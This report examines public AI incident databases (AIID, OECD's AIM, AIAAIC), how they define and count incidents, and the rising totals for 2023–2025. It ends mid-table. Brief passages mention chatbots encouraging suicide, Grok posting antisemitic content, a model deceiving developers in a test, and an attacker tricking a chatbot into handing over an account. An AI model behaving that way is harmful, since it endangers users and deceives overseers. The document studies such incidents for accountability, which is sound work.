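# Documented AI Safety Incidents, 2023 to 2025: What the Counts Show and What Goes Unreported

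## Who records AI incidents, and how an entry is made

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to harm. Examples include a driverless car killing a pedestrian and a false face-recognition match leading police to arrest the wrong person. Three public collections record such events, drawing mainly on the news. Outside contributors and a small editorial staff compile the AI Incident Database (AIID). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The third collection is AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). The MIT AI Incident Tracker and Stanford University's AI Index reuse the AIID's records. Each of the three collections turns news stories into entries differently, and its totals depend heavily on how it does this.

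### The aviation model

Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, began work on the AIID in late 2018, he writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), a look back at the project's first eight years. In the founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), he argued that commercial aviation owes much of its safety to a shared archive of past failures, and that companies developing AI kept repeating the same mistakes because they had no such archive.

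Aviation records include both accidents, which involve deaths or substantial damage, and incidents, in which the risk of an accident rises substantially. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it becomes an accident if the crew are burned while putting it out. McGregor cited an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, after decades of improvements to safety systems and training. His second model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public list of software security flaws that held about 141,000 entries by 2020. The AIID copied two features of the CVE system, which gives each flaw a number that anyone can cite and lets outsiders build their own severity scores on top of the list.

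US law requires the aviation industry to report accidents and incidents to the Federal Aviation Administration, but the AI Incident Database (AIID) could not copy this system because no comparable duty existed for AI, as its *Initial Collection Methodology* explains. The project therefore began with incidents that the popular or research press had covered. Its first host was the Partnership on AI, which is funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil-society groups. Sam Yoon, a research assistant, drew keywords from links that two researchers had already collected, searched Google for them and read the promising results on the first three pages. By late 2020 the AIID held more than 1,000 reports. The methodology advises readers to treat the contents as "public incidents", not as everything the industry knows to have happened.

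McGregor expected companies and governments to keep their own incident records and share them. He and his colleagues named the organisation that now runs the database the Responsible AI Collaborative to signal this. That network "has not materialized in the way we hoped", McGregor wrote in June 2026. He blames companies' fear of liability and the political difficulty governments face in collecting data that could add to that liability. Eight years on, the AIID still depends on published material and on the people who send it in.

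### How a report becomes an entry in the AIID

The AIID keeps two kinds of record. A report is a single source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a social media post. An incident is the editors' short, numbered account of one event, to which they attach every report about it. In the 2020 version, for example, incident 3 grouped 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. Counts of AI incidents based on the AIID are counts of the editors' accounts.

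Anyone can start the process. A contributor fills in a web form with the document's address, title, author, publication date and full text, and marks it either as an incident or as an "issue", the AIID's word for a danger that has not yet led to a qualifying event. Current practice from that point on appears in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), by the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, and McGregor. The first task is to search for an existing record of the same event, under alternative spellings, place names, case names and the names of the companies involved. The editor then puts five questions to the material:

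1. Does it describe a specific event?
2. Can one identify an AI system in it?
3. Did that system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials?

Many submissions fail, and *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) reported that a backlog of them had built up in the review queue by December 2022.

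If the event is already in the database, the editor adds the new report to the existing record. A later lawsuit, recall or regulator's inquiry normally counts as part of the same incident. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates, the editor adds its notice to the original entry. If the event is new, the editor opens a record and writes a cautious title and a description of about 500 characters. The editor also names the alleged developer, the organisation or person that used the system, the harmed parties and the system itself. Finally, the record is checked against the source. The editors do not investigate whether the allegations are true, but they are supposed to word each entry so that it separates allegations from established facts.

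Deciding where one event ends and another begins is harder than the rules suggest. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused many families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The AIID has a single entry for the scandal, though a separate entry for each family would also be defensible. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses this case and the crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, where news reports often lack the detail needed to tell one accident from another. One AIID entry covers a federal inquiry that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Conversely, the current guide allows separate entries for a coordinated campaign and one notable event within it. The number of incidents is therefore a poor guide to the number of people harmed, even among the events the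 database lists.

Editors date an incident by the event if they can, and otherwise by a filing or publication date. A year's total can therefore keep growing long after the year ends. In September 2026, for example, the AI Incident Database added incident 1690, the case of a Kansas police lieutenant arrested in 2022 for using a licence-plate reader network to watch his estranged wife. Under the dating rule, that case raises the total for 2022.

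### The people who feed the AIID

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AIID had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous ones. The AIID's correspondence with contributors indicates that most of them send in articles they happen to read rather than searching for incidents. Some set up keyword alerts or run searches, and a few use language models and Google Translate to cover sources in other languages.

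The work is less widely spread than even the figure of 123 suggests. The AI Incident Database's leaderboard, which shows the same 934 anonymous submissions, credits Atherton with 3,336 reports, about 57 percent of the total. The next named contributor, former data editor Khoa Lam, has 417. Atherton also leads in new incidents, with 902 to Lam's 93. The site names only Atherton and McGregor as incident editors.

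This concentration is fairly recent. In May 2024 the database listed 657 incidents, of which Atherton had submitted 149 (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*). By mid-2026 the database had grown by about 800 incidents and Atherton's tally by about 750. The two tallies may not have been counted in exactly the same way, and a lead editor may well enter material that other people have found. Still, one person seems to have handled nearly everything the AIID added in those two years. The number of incidents it lists for a given year must depend partly on how many hours that person and a few others can spare.

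Limited funding also constrains the databases. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed five AI incident databases in 2024, including the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC. Such databases rely mainly on reports from citizens, volunteers for data entry and irregular donations, according to CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*. Software could do some of this work. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes a tool that compares each new report with existing incidents and shows the editor likely matches.

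### AIM: language models reading the news

The OECD's monitor, which entered its first phase in 2023, does without contributors and most of the editing. It takes its news articles from Event Registry, a commercial platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure the monitor has used since November 2024 and the language models it used as of 2025.

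The system first retrieves the clusters of articles that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts, such as machine learning or self-driving cars. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, processes the summary of each cluster and removes those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the system counts those labels to settle the cluster's final label. If a cluster was first labelled an incident but two of its three articles describe a hazard, it is relabelled a hazard. If no article describes either, the system drops the cluster. Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three articles by different outlets.

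In the last step, the system checks for duplicates. It finds the ten existing entries whose summaries most resemble the new one, and a language model judges whether any of them belongs with it. About 1,000 clusters enter the process each day. The OECD puts the average output at around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another.

AIM handles long-running coverage poorly. The system runs every day on events that are one to four days old, and it keeps attaching articles to an event for four days. The OECD says an article that appears later is "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". Coverage of a serious case usually lasts much longer, with a lawsuit months afterwards and perhaps a verdict after years. AIM may therefore list the same case several times, whereas the AIID would file all the coverage under one number. Mengesha and colleagues also found that AIM picks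 up many composite narratives, which are stories about a pattern or a general danger rather than a single event.

Duplicates and composite narratives can greatly inflate a count taken from AIM. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, three individual cases remained. This was one search on a subject that attracts a lot of commentary, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about AIM's size. In mid-2026 AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AIID had 1,460 incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which pools records from all three collections, allows for the problem by treating entries dated up to 45 days apart as possible accounts of the same incident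 and using a language model to screen the AIM events that neither of the other two covers.

AIM's series also has a break in November 2024, when the OECD replaced the older machine-learning techniques it had used to identify incidents. As of 2025, it was still reclassifying the earlier entries by the new method.

### AIAAIC

AIAAIC grew out of a list that Charlie Pownall, a specialist in reputation management, was already keeping when McGregor published his 2020 paper. It works broadly like the AIID, in that anyone may submit a case and a reviewer looks at it before publication. Agarwal and Nene confirmed this by submitting an incident to each database. The repository is a Google Sheet. Each entry gives the system, its developer and user, the technology and its purpose, what prompted the news coverage, and the ethical issues and harms involved.

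AIAAIC has a wider scope than the AIID because it includes controversies as well as incidents. Agarwal and Nene point to entries on Adobe training its Firefly image generator on competitors' images and on journals that published papers with AI-written introductions, and they doubt that every definition of an AI incident would cover these. The wider scope may partly explain why AIAAIC was larger in May 2024, with 905 entries to the AIID's 657. AIAAIC is also harder for outsiders to examine. It does not name its contributors, so nobody can repeat the calculation that shows how few people contribute to the AIID, and only paying members can see its data on harms.

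The three collections overlap, so adding their sizes would count some incidents more than once. AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the incidents in the AIID by May 2024, and all three collections draw on much the same press. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 9,705 entries, with 1,200 from the AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from AIM, and did not remove the duplicates between them.

### Projects that reuse the AIID's records

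The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes incidents that the AIID's editors have accepted and classifies them by type of risk and severity of harm. McGregor had planned for such additions to the AIID from the start, following the CVE model, and CSET had earlier built a scheme for classifying harms in the same records. Any event missing from the AIID is also missing from the tracker.

The AI Index, an annual report from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), collects no incident records either. Its much-quoted yearly totals, including the 362 incidents for 2025, come from the AIID. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also charts monthly figures from AIM, which logged 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AIID's total for all of 2025. The Index nonetheless keeps the AIID as its primary source for its "reliability and stable incident records". According to the report, human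 editors produce better records than an automated system, but they add incidents more slowly and lean towards English-language media and highly visible cases.

"Stable" can describe only the individual records. According to a footnote in the same report, the AIID keeps revising its totals, including those for past years, so the figures in the Index may not match those on the AIID's site.

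## What counts as an incident

The AIID, the OECD and AIAAIC each define an incident differently. For the AIID, Atherton and McGregor define it as "an alleged harm or near harm event", affecting people, property or the environment, in which an AI system "is implicated". The OECD counts only harm that has occurred, and lists the kinds of harm it means. AIAAIC's scope is wider than either, and includes algorithms and automation in general. The same event could therefore count as an incident in one collection and not in another, for example when a company trains a model on artists' pictures without permission, a bank clerk stops a customer from paying a voice-cloning fraudster, or a laboratory catches its model misbehaving in a test.

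### The three definitions

The OECD's wording comes from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, who drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. An incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or other harm to people's health, including their mental health
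- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes the financial and electoral systems
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

These categories are broad. Perset and Aranda place hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation under human rights, and financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation under property. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" any of these harms. The OECD also has two higher grades, serious incidents and disasters. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure. A disaster disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what is serious.

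AIAAIC's definition of an incident, as Agarwal and Nene quote it, is "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public and is a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis", so an event that stays secret does not count. On its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC invites reports of anything "driven by or relating to" these technologies. It says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where a system's opacity contributed to a backlash. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, AIAAIC began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI. The broad scope fits that history, because a company can damage its reputation without injuring anyone.

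| | AIID | OECD | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | Harm or near harm | Actual harm of a listed kind | A disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, or a controversy |
| Role of AI | Without the AI system, the harm would probably not have happened in the same way | Development, use or malfunction leads to the harm, directly or indirectly | The event is driven by, or relates to, AI, algorithms or automation |
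| Near miss | Incident | Hazard | No separate category in the definition |
| Danger without an event | Issue | Hazard | Possibly a controversy |

Experts have never agreed on a line between AI and other algorithms, or on which harms to attribute to them. The AI Incident Database therefore adopted "adaptive criteria", under which editors supplement its short definition of an incident with a much longer, growing set of rules for accepting or rejecting reports. Editors may also depart from a rule when applying it strictly would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence. As a result, what counts as an incident can change from one year to the next, even though the short definition has barely changed.

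### Incidents, issues and variants

The AIID began with a single category. In 2022 its review queue had a backlog of reports about dangers that had not yet caused a harmful event, and McGregor and colleagues proposed a second category for them. They took the idea from the CVE system, which separates a known weakness in web server software from an event in which a server exposes private data. In the AIID's terms, the event is an incident and the weakness is an issue, defined as an alleged harm "that has yet to occur or be detected".

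In a blog post on the change, McGregor and colleagues gave three examples of reports that did not describe incidents. One concerned a Chinese "AI prosecutor" that could supposedly press charges with 97 percent accuracy, but had not yet harmed anyone. Another was a warning about deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) in online relationships that described no specific case. The third covered research showing that slight changes to street signs could fool machine-learning systems, a weakness that nobody had yet exploited.

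The editors wanted the extra category for harder cases, such as the Israeli security forces' use of facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The AIID had received at least nine reports about it, which the editors held back until someone documented a misidentification. They could have treated the system's presence as itself a violation of the rights to privacy and non-discrimination, but the guards might impose the same harms without it, so it was unclear whether the AI made the difference. Filing the reports as issues kept them in the database while that question remained open. McGregor and colleagues thought the category would also help if governments came to penalise companies for failing to disclose incidents, because a company could disclose a problem first and settle its classification later.

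The same paper introduced the variant, a further incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already listed. It used the same checkpoints as its example. If every misidentification there became known, creating a separate record for each would overwhelm the editors. Under the proposed numbering, a variant takes the original incident's number plus a suffix, so a thousand variants would leave the number of main entries unchanged. McGregor and colleagues also had in mind generative models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, because these could produce thousands of similar failures that nobody reports.

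Editors now use the category sparingly. Atherton and McGregor advise them instead to link two related incidents if the system behind either event is unknown or the harm came about in a substantially different way. Editors may also open a new record when merging repeated events would hide differences in who was involved, where the events happened or how institutions responded. Two editors could therefore count different numbers of incidents in the same series of failures.

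The AIID's "issue" category is similar to the OECD's "hazard". In 2024, Paeth and colleagues expected "hazard" to become the dominant term and planned to align the two categories. The AIID's October 2026 guide still uses "issue", and the two categories still differ on near misses.

### How much the AI must contribute

Many harmful events involve AI in some way, so a collection needs a rule for deciding when the connection is close enough. The AIID uses a counterfactual test, which excludes an event if the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the main cause. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI programme exposes employees' data because of ordinary mistakes in access control. This event falls outside the database because no AI system caused the leak, even if the data was meant for AI.

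CSET classifies harms using a stricter test, which the AI Incident Database (AIID) describes in *CSETv1 Charts*. An entity must have experienced a harm event or issue, and that harm must be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Some AIID incidents do not meet this standard, according to the same page.

The OECD's test is looser because it accepts indirect causes and covers a system's development as well as its use. Perset and Aranda give the example of training a model on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright before anyone uses the model. Agarwal and Nene questioned AIAAIC entries including one on Adobe's use of competitors' images to train Firefly, but they were working from an earlier OECD wording that did not mention intellectual property. Under the 2024 definition, the case could qualify if the training broke copyright law. It would probably fail the AIID's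 test, which excludes stories in which AI only receives the data.

What counts as an incident also depends on the definition of "AI system". The OECD defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The AIID bases its definition on capabilities that people commonly associate with human intelligence, and treats the surrounding operators, databases and workflows as part of the system. AIAAIC does not need to decide whether a system is AI, because its scope includes automated processes without AI.

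### Allegations and near misses

An allegation is enough for the AIID to list an event. McGregor and colleagues wrote in a 2022 post that most decisions depend on whether someone alleges that an event meets the criteria. The database can therefore list a case long before a court or regulator rules on it, but some entries will turn out to be wrong. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, for example because experts dispute that a video was a deepfake, editors should revise the record and may have to reclassify or remove it.

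The OECD's definition does not include the word "alleged." But the OECD's monitor (AIM) applies that definition to news articles that the OECD does not check for accuracy, so in practice an AIM incident is also an event that someone has reported as harmful.

Near misses create a larger gap between the two. In the AIID, a near miss counts as an incident if the AI system helped set off events that could readily have caused harm and something independent of the system prevented it. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually does not qualify, because the safeguard worked as designed. If a bank employee stops a victim from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, that is a near harm. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually a product error or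 an issue.

Perset and Aranda class all near misses as hazards, so the bank employee's intervention would count as a hazard in AIM but as an incident in the AIID. Incident 8, an early AIID entry about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, would also be a hazard in the OECD's terms if nobody was hurt. The two collections' incident totals are not directly comparable, because the AIID's includes near misses and AIM's is supposed to leave them out.

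The AIID also requires a minimum level of harm. A court filing that needed correction or an unjustified account suspension may qualify. Thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage would not be enough unless the outage had a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care. The OECD's definition of an ordinary incident has no explicit minimum.

### Events without clear edges

All three definitions work best for an event like a car crash, which has a date, a place and a known victim. Paeth and colleagues, who edited or studied the AIID's records, describe four kinds of case that fit the definitions less well.

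Some harms have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, nobody knows exactly when the faulty algorithm entered the decision process. The harm also continued well after the false accusations, as families struggled with debt and authorities took many children into foster care. Disinformation campaigns are also hard to separate into incidents because they keep changing and often span several countries. The AIID has an entry for a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, because that episode had enough reporting of its own. For other Russian operations, it has entries that each cover a whole campaign, partly because journalists had merged the separate events into a larger story.

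A second difficulty, which Paeth and colleagues call multiplicity, is that one widely used system can repeat the same failure many times. A translation program may reproduce the same gender bias for many users, and even a small rate of false answers from a popular chatbot can affect thousands of people. The AIID handles this mainly through variants. Paeth and colleagues also see a place for specialised collections, such as the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, that apply expert knowledge to one type of event.

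An AI system can harm society even when no harm to a particular person can be identified. Incident 348 is an allegation that YouTube's recommendation system showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the election's legitimacy. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, but the effect on public debate could be serious. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID chose to include such cases. The 2026 guide seems stricter. Under it, editors should classify a report as an issue, not an incident, if the source presents only a statistical disparity or a general risk, without identifiable events. Incident 348 might not qualify if someone submitted it today. The guide reserves broad revisions of old records for planned projects, so the database probably contains entries from different years that met different standards.

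Finally, some facts are missing, and careful editing cannot supply them. News reports rarely describe a system's technical details. Even the company that runs the system may lack them because its logs were inadequate or destroyed. Causation is even harder to establish, because the counterfactual test depends on what would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report.

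The AIID's classification schemes handle this uncertainty better than its basic records do. Annotators using the Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme, which covers technical causes, mark each cause as known or potential and save the passage that supports it. CSET's annotators can answer "maybe" to some questions. CSET reduced disagreements between its annotators by refining definitions and examples, but could not eliminate them. Intangible harms remained especially difficult because annotators often could not tell whether a harm had occurred or had only been possible.

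### Five hard cases

The 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI uses three cases from 2025 to illustrate AI incidents. In July, users of X shared posts in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, used antisemitic language and praised Hitler when prompted. The posts followed an update that had relaxed Grok's safety filters. xAI removed the content and temporarily stopped the chatbot from replying in text. The case fits the OECD's definition fairly clearly, because hate speech counts as a breach of fundamental rights. An offensive answer is not automatically an incident under the AIID's rules, but this case probably qualifies because the posts were public, repeated and widely shared. The same words in a private chat might well not have qualified. xAI described a failure of content controls, while critics blamed the decision to weaken them. Neither definition requires an editor to settle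 that dispute, and many offensive posts can make up one incident.

In the second case, fraudsters used deepfake videos and fake accounts to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong. Many of the victims were older women who believed they were in a private relationship with him, and some sent money. One nearly divorced her husband and planned to cross the country to meet the scammer. The OECD's definition explicitly covers deliberate misuse, and the AIID accepts it too. Romance fraud is much older than deepfakes, but the videos helped convince these victims, so the case probably passes the counterfactual test. It is less clear how many incidents to count. The AI Index dates the case to March 2025, when Jin Dong spoke publicly about a wave of scams, and does not attribute them to a single group. An editor could reasonably create one entry for the wave, or a separate one for the woman who nearly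 divorced.

The connection to AI is weakest in the case of Joann Fabrics, an American retailer that filed for its second bankruptcy in January 2025. Scammers set up imitation websites offering steep discounts. Shoppers never received their orders, and many later found that criminals had their card details. The harm is clear, but the AI Index's account names no AI tool behind these sites and quotes no admission that the scammers used one. It relies on cybersecurity experts, who said that AI makes it much easier to clone a shop and produce dozens of versions. People could build fake shops without AI, so an editor would need better evidence that AI made a difference here. CSET's requirement of a direct link to an AI system's behaviour would be even harder to meet. AIAAIC could accept the case just because it relates to AI.

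A company's own statistics can also become an entry. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and AIID has an entry based on this statement. Mengesha and colleagues found it when they searched AIID and AIM for self-harm cases involving chatbots. Of the 12 matching entries for 2025, only six concerned individual people. Three reported safety tests, and three were composite narratives, which covered OpenAI's statement, a warning from the American Psychological Association, and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas.

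OpenAI's percentage measures the share of users who show signs of distress, not the share the chatbot harmed. Under the 2026 guide, editors should exclude aggregate claims that they cannot break down into identifiable events, although this entry may have been added under earlier practice. Mengesha and colleagues tried to count harms instead of entries, using software to estimate the number of harmful conversations in each entry. Their totals were two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, with nearly all of the increase coming from the OpenAI statement and the assessment of chatbot personas.

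The remaining case is a model that misbehaves in a company's internal tests without affecting anyone outside. The AIID normally excludes errors that stay within testing, along with demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited. The OECD could class such behaviour as a hazard, since hazards can arise at any stage of a system's life, but AIM would detect it only if the press covered it. The AIID does make exceptions, such as the three safety tests that Mengesha and colleagues found. CSET's annotation form, which the AIID publishes, also has a question for marking cases that were tests or demonstrations in controlled conditions. A test that escaped those conditions and endangered an outsider's computer system would presumably count as an ordinary incident.

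### Broad and narrow senses of "safety incident"

People use "AI safety incident" in two senses. The broad sense covers any harm that involves AI, including fraud by people whose AI tools work as intended. The narrow sense covers only cases where the system itself behaves unsafely, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a chatbot encouraging a user to attempt suicide. The Jin Dong and Joann Fabrics scams fit only the broad sense. Grok's posts fit the narrow one, even if a company decision made them more likely.

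Atherton and McGregor make a similar distinction between misuse and failure, and add security incidents, in which someone exploits an AI system or gives it unsafe authority. These categories can overlap. If an attacker persuades a customer-service chatbot to hand over another person's account, a human intended the harm, but the chatbot should also have refused. What counts also depends on the term used. Paeth and colleagues note that "AI accident" nominally excludes deliberate harm, whereas "algorithmic trouble" covers any event in which an algorithm causes anxiety or concern.

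It is useful to count misuse as an incident because a fraud victim loses the same money whether or not the software malfunctioned, and developers can do something about misuse, for example by limiting what their tools will produce. But someone who wants to know whether AI systems are becoming harder to control needs the narrow definition, and has to separate malfunctions from misuse.

Classification schemes can help with this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes schemes that record why an incident happened from those that record what harm it caused. CSET's scheme records harm, so a deepfake fraud and a malfunctioning banking system could both appear under financial loss. The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal scheme is more useful here because it records who or what caused the harm and whether it was intentional. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme records technical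 failures, which many cases of misuse do not involve. As of Paeth and colleagues' 2024 paper, annotators had applied it to only 188 of the AIID's more than 750 incidents, and CSET's scheme to 214.

The AI Index's figure of 362 incidents for 2025 uses the broad sense of "incident", because it is the AIID's total and the AIID includes misuse. It can therefore include a scam in which the AI worked perfectly, but it normally leaves out a model that deceived its developers during a test. Safety is one of 14 dimensions in the Index's framework for responsible AI, which also include privacy, fairness and security, and Stanford HAI says that its incident data cut across all three layers of that framework. The same chapter uses the OECD's definition for a survey in which companies reported their own AI incidents.

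## How the counts rose, and which events make up the rise

The AIID listed fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, according to the 2026 AI Index from Stanford HAI. The Index's totals are 149 for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, so the number more than doubled in two years. Fake images, video and audio, often made for fraud, seem to account for most of the increase. The growth rate is less certain, because the AIID keeps adding incidents to past years and the Index's totals come from different stages of that process.

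### Three editions of the AI Index

Reuel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, reported 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4 percent more than in 2023, which implies a 2023 total of 149. The next edition reported 362 incidents for 2025, a rise of 55 percent. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on evaluating advanced AI models, quotes all three totals as a single series.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) reported 123 incidents for 2023, 32.3 percent more than in 2022, which puts 2022 at 93. The following edition reported 149 for 2023, an increase of 26 incidents, or 21 percent, over the earlier figure.

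The figure of 123 probably dates from January 2024. Surfshark, a company that sells privacy software, counted the AIID's entries on 16 January 2024 and found 54 incidents for the first quarter of 2023, 33 for the second, 14 for the third and 22 for the fourth, which also total 123. Editors had had the least time to enter events from late 2023, so Surfshark was premature in taking the low numbers for those months as a sign that companies were starting to prevent incidents. Late entries cannot explain the whole decline, though. Even if all 26 entries added the following year belonged to the second half of 2023, that half would have had 62 incidents, against 87 in the first.

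Late entries also distort growth rates. The 2025 edition compared the first count for 2024 with a 2023 total that included an extra year of late entries. If it had used the first count for 2023, growth would have been 89 percent. The 2026 edition, however, keeps the 2025 edition's count of 233 incidents for 2024, so its growth rate compares two first counts.

| Years compared | Growth as published | Growth between first counts |
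|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | 32% (93 to 123) | No first count for 2022 from the AIID |
| 2023 to 2024 | 56% (149 to 233) | 89% (123 to 233) |
| 2024 to 2025 | 55% (233 to 362) | 55% (233 to 362) |

The first counts show growth slowing from 89 to 55 percent, while the published rates for the last two years suggest steady growth. The first counts are easier to compare, provided the editors worked through new material at a similar speed each winter. If the 2024 total also grew by 21 percent in its first year, it would now be about 282, and the 2025 total of 362 would be only 28 percent higher.

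### Late entries for 2025

The total for 2025 has also grown since the AI Index published it. The AIID's lead editor lists new additions in a blog post every three months. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 incidents added from February to April 2026, including 33 from 2025, ten from 2024 and four from earlier years. Atherton reported another 148 added from May to July, including 41 from 2025, four from 2024, eight from earlier years and four with no date.

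Those two batches added 74 incidents to the 2025 total. If Stanford HAI took its figure of 362 by the end of January 2026, the total had reached about 436 by the end of July. That is a 20 percent rise in six months, about as much as the 2023 total rose between two editions of the Index.

Some incidents were added late because they were reported late. A lawsuit filed in January 2026 alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a Colorado man's suicide in November 2025. Others are in the database because an editor searched for them. In early 2026 Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for incidents the AIID had missed. One was a fake endorsement by the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić from December 2023. Another search began with reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election in June 2026 and worked backwards through the local press. As a result,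 Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 political incidents added from May to July.

A yearly total from the AIID is therefore meaningful only with the date it was retrieved. Copies of the series can quickly go out of date. In April 2026, Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* still showed figures from a year earlier. The AI Incident Database's own *Apps and Summaries* lists live charts of incidents over time and of reporting lag, the gap between an incident and the first report about it.

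### The other two collections

AIM has much higher totals than the AIID. Its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326, according to Stanford HAI. At that average, AIM would list about 3,900 incidents a year, nearly eleven times the AIID's total for 2025. Most of the difference probably comes from AIM's automated search of news in many languages, and from its duplicates and composite narratives.

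One story may explain part of the January peak. In late December 2025, an update to Grok let users make sexualised images of real women and children. Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, for TIME magazine, that by one estimate Grok was producing 6,700 such images an hour, and that Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it. Because AIM has trouble with long-running coverage, a scandal of this size could have produced many entries.

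According to the OECD, AIM listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards by 5 December 2026, up from about 14,500 in mid-2026. Some of the roughly 5,000 additions may be older events, because the OECD has been reclassifying its early entries. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention.

The AI Index took its figures from AIAAIC before switching to the AIID. The 2023 edition showed a 26-fold increase in AIAAIC's yearly count between 2012 and 2021, according to The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing*. That edition gave no final figure for 2022 because AIAAIC took a long time to verify its entries. A year later, using the AIID, the Index reported more than twentyfold growth since 2013. The two collections showed similar growth over their first decade, although both started from very low numbers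 and old incidents would have been hard to find later.

AIAAIC and the AIID have also grown by similar amounts since May 2024. By the date of the dataset used in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, AIAAIC had gained 573 entries and the AIID had gained 543. AIAAIC has the wider scope, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence.

All three collections show a steep rise, with the fastest growth in recent years. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found the same pattern in 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from all three. The numbers were low and flat until the mid-2010s, rose sharply from about 2020 and rose faster still after 2022. Because the collections agree, the rise is unlikely to result from how one database is edited, but all three depend on the news, so a common cause such as greater press interest remains possible.

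### The AIID's running total and the figures for 2026

The AIID's running total includes all its incidents, whatever year they happened in. It was 657 in May 2024 and had passed 750 by September, when Paeth and colleagues published their paper on editing the database. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,200 incidents, with 5,300 reports attached, for 13 October 2025. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives 1,366 for March 2026, and Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 in mid-2026. The MIT AI Incident Tracker had classified 1,600 by November, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

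Incident numbers show in more detail how fast the editors are working. The AIID numbers new incidents in sequence, though the highest number is somewhat above the actual total. According to two successive roundups by Atherton, it used numbers 1153 to 1253 from August to October 2025 and 1254 to 1361 from November to January. In mid-November 2026 the latest incident on the AIID home page was number 1828.

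| Period | New incident numbers | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
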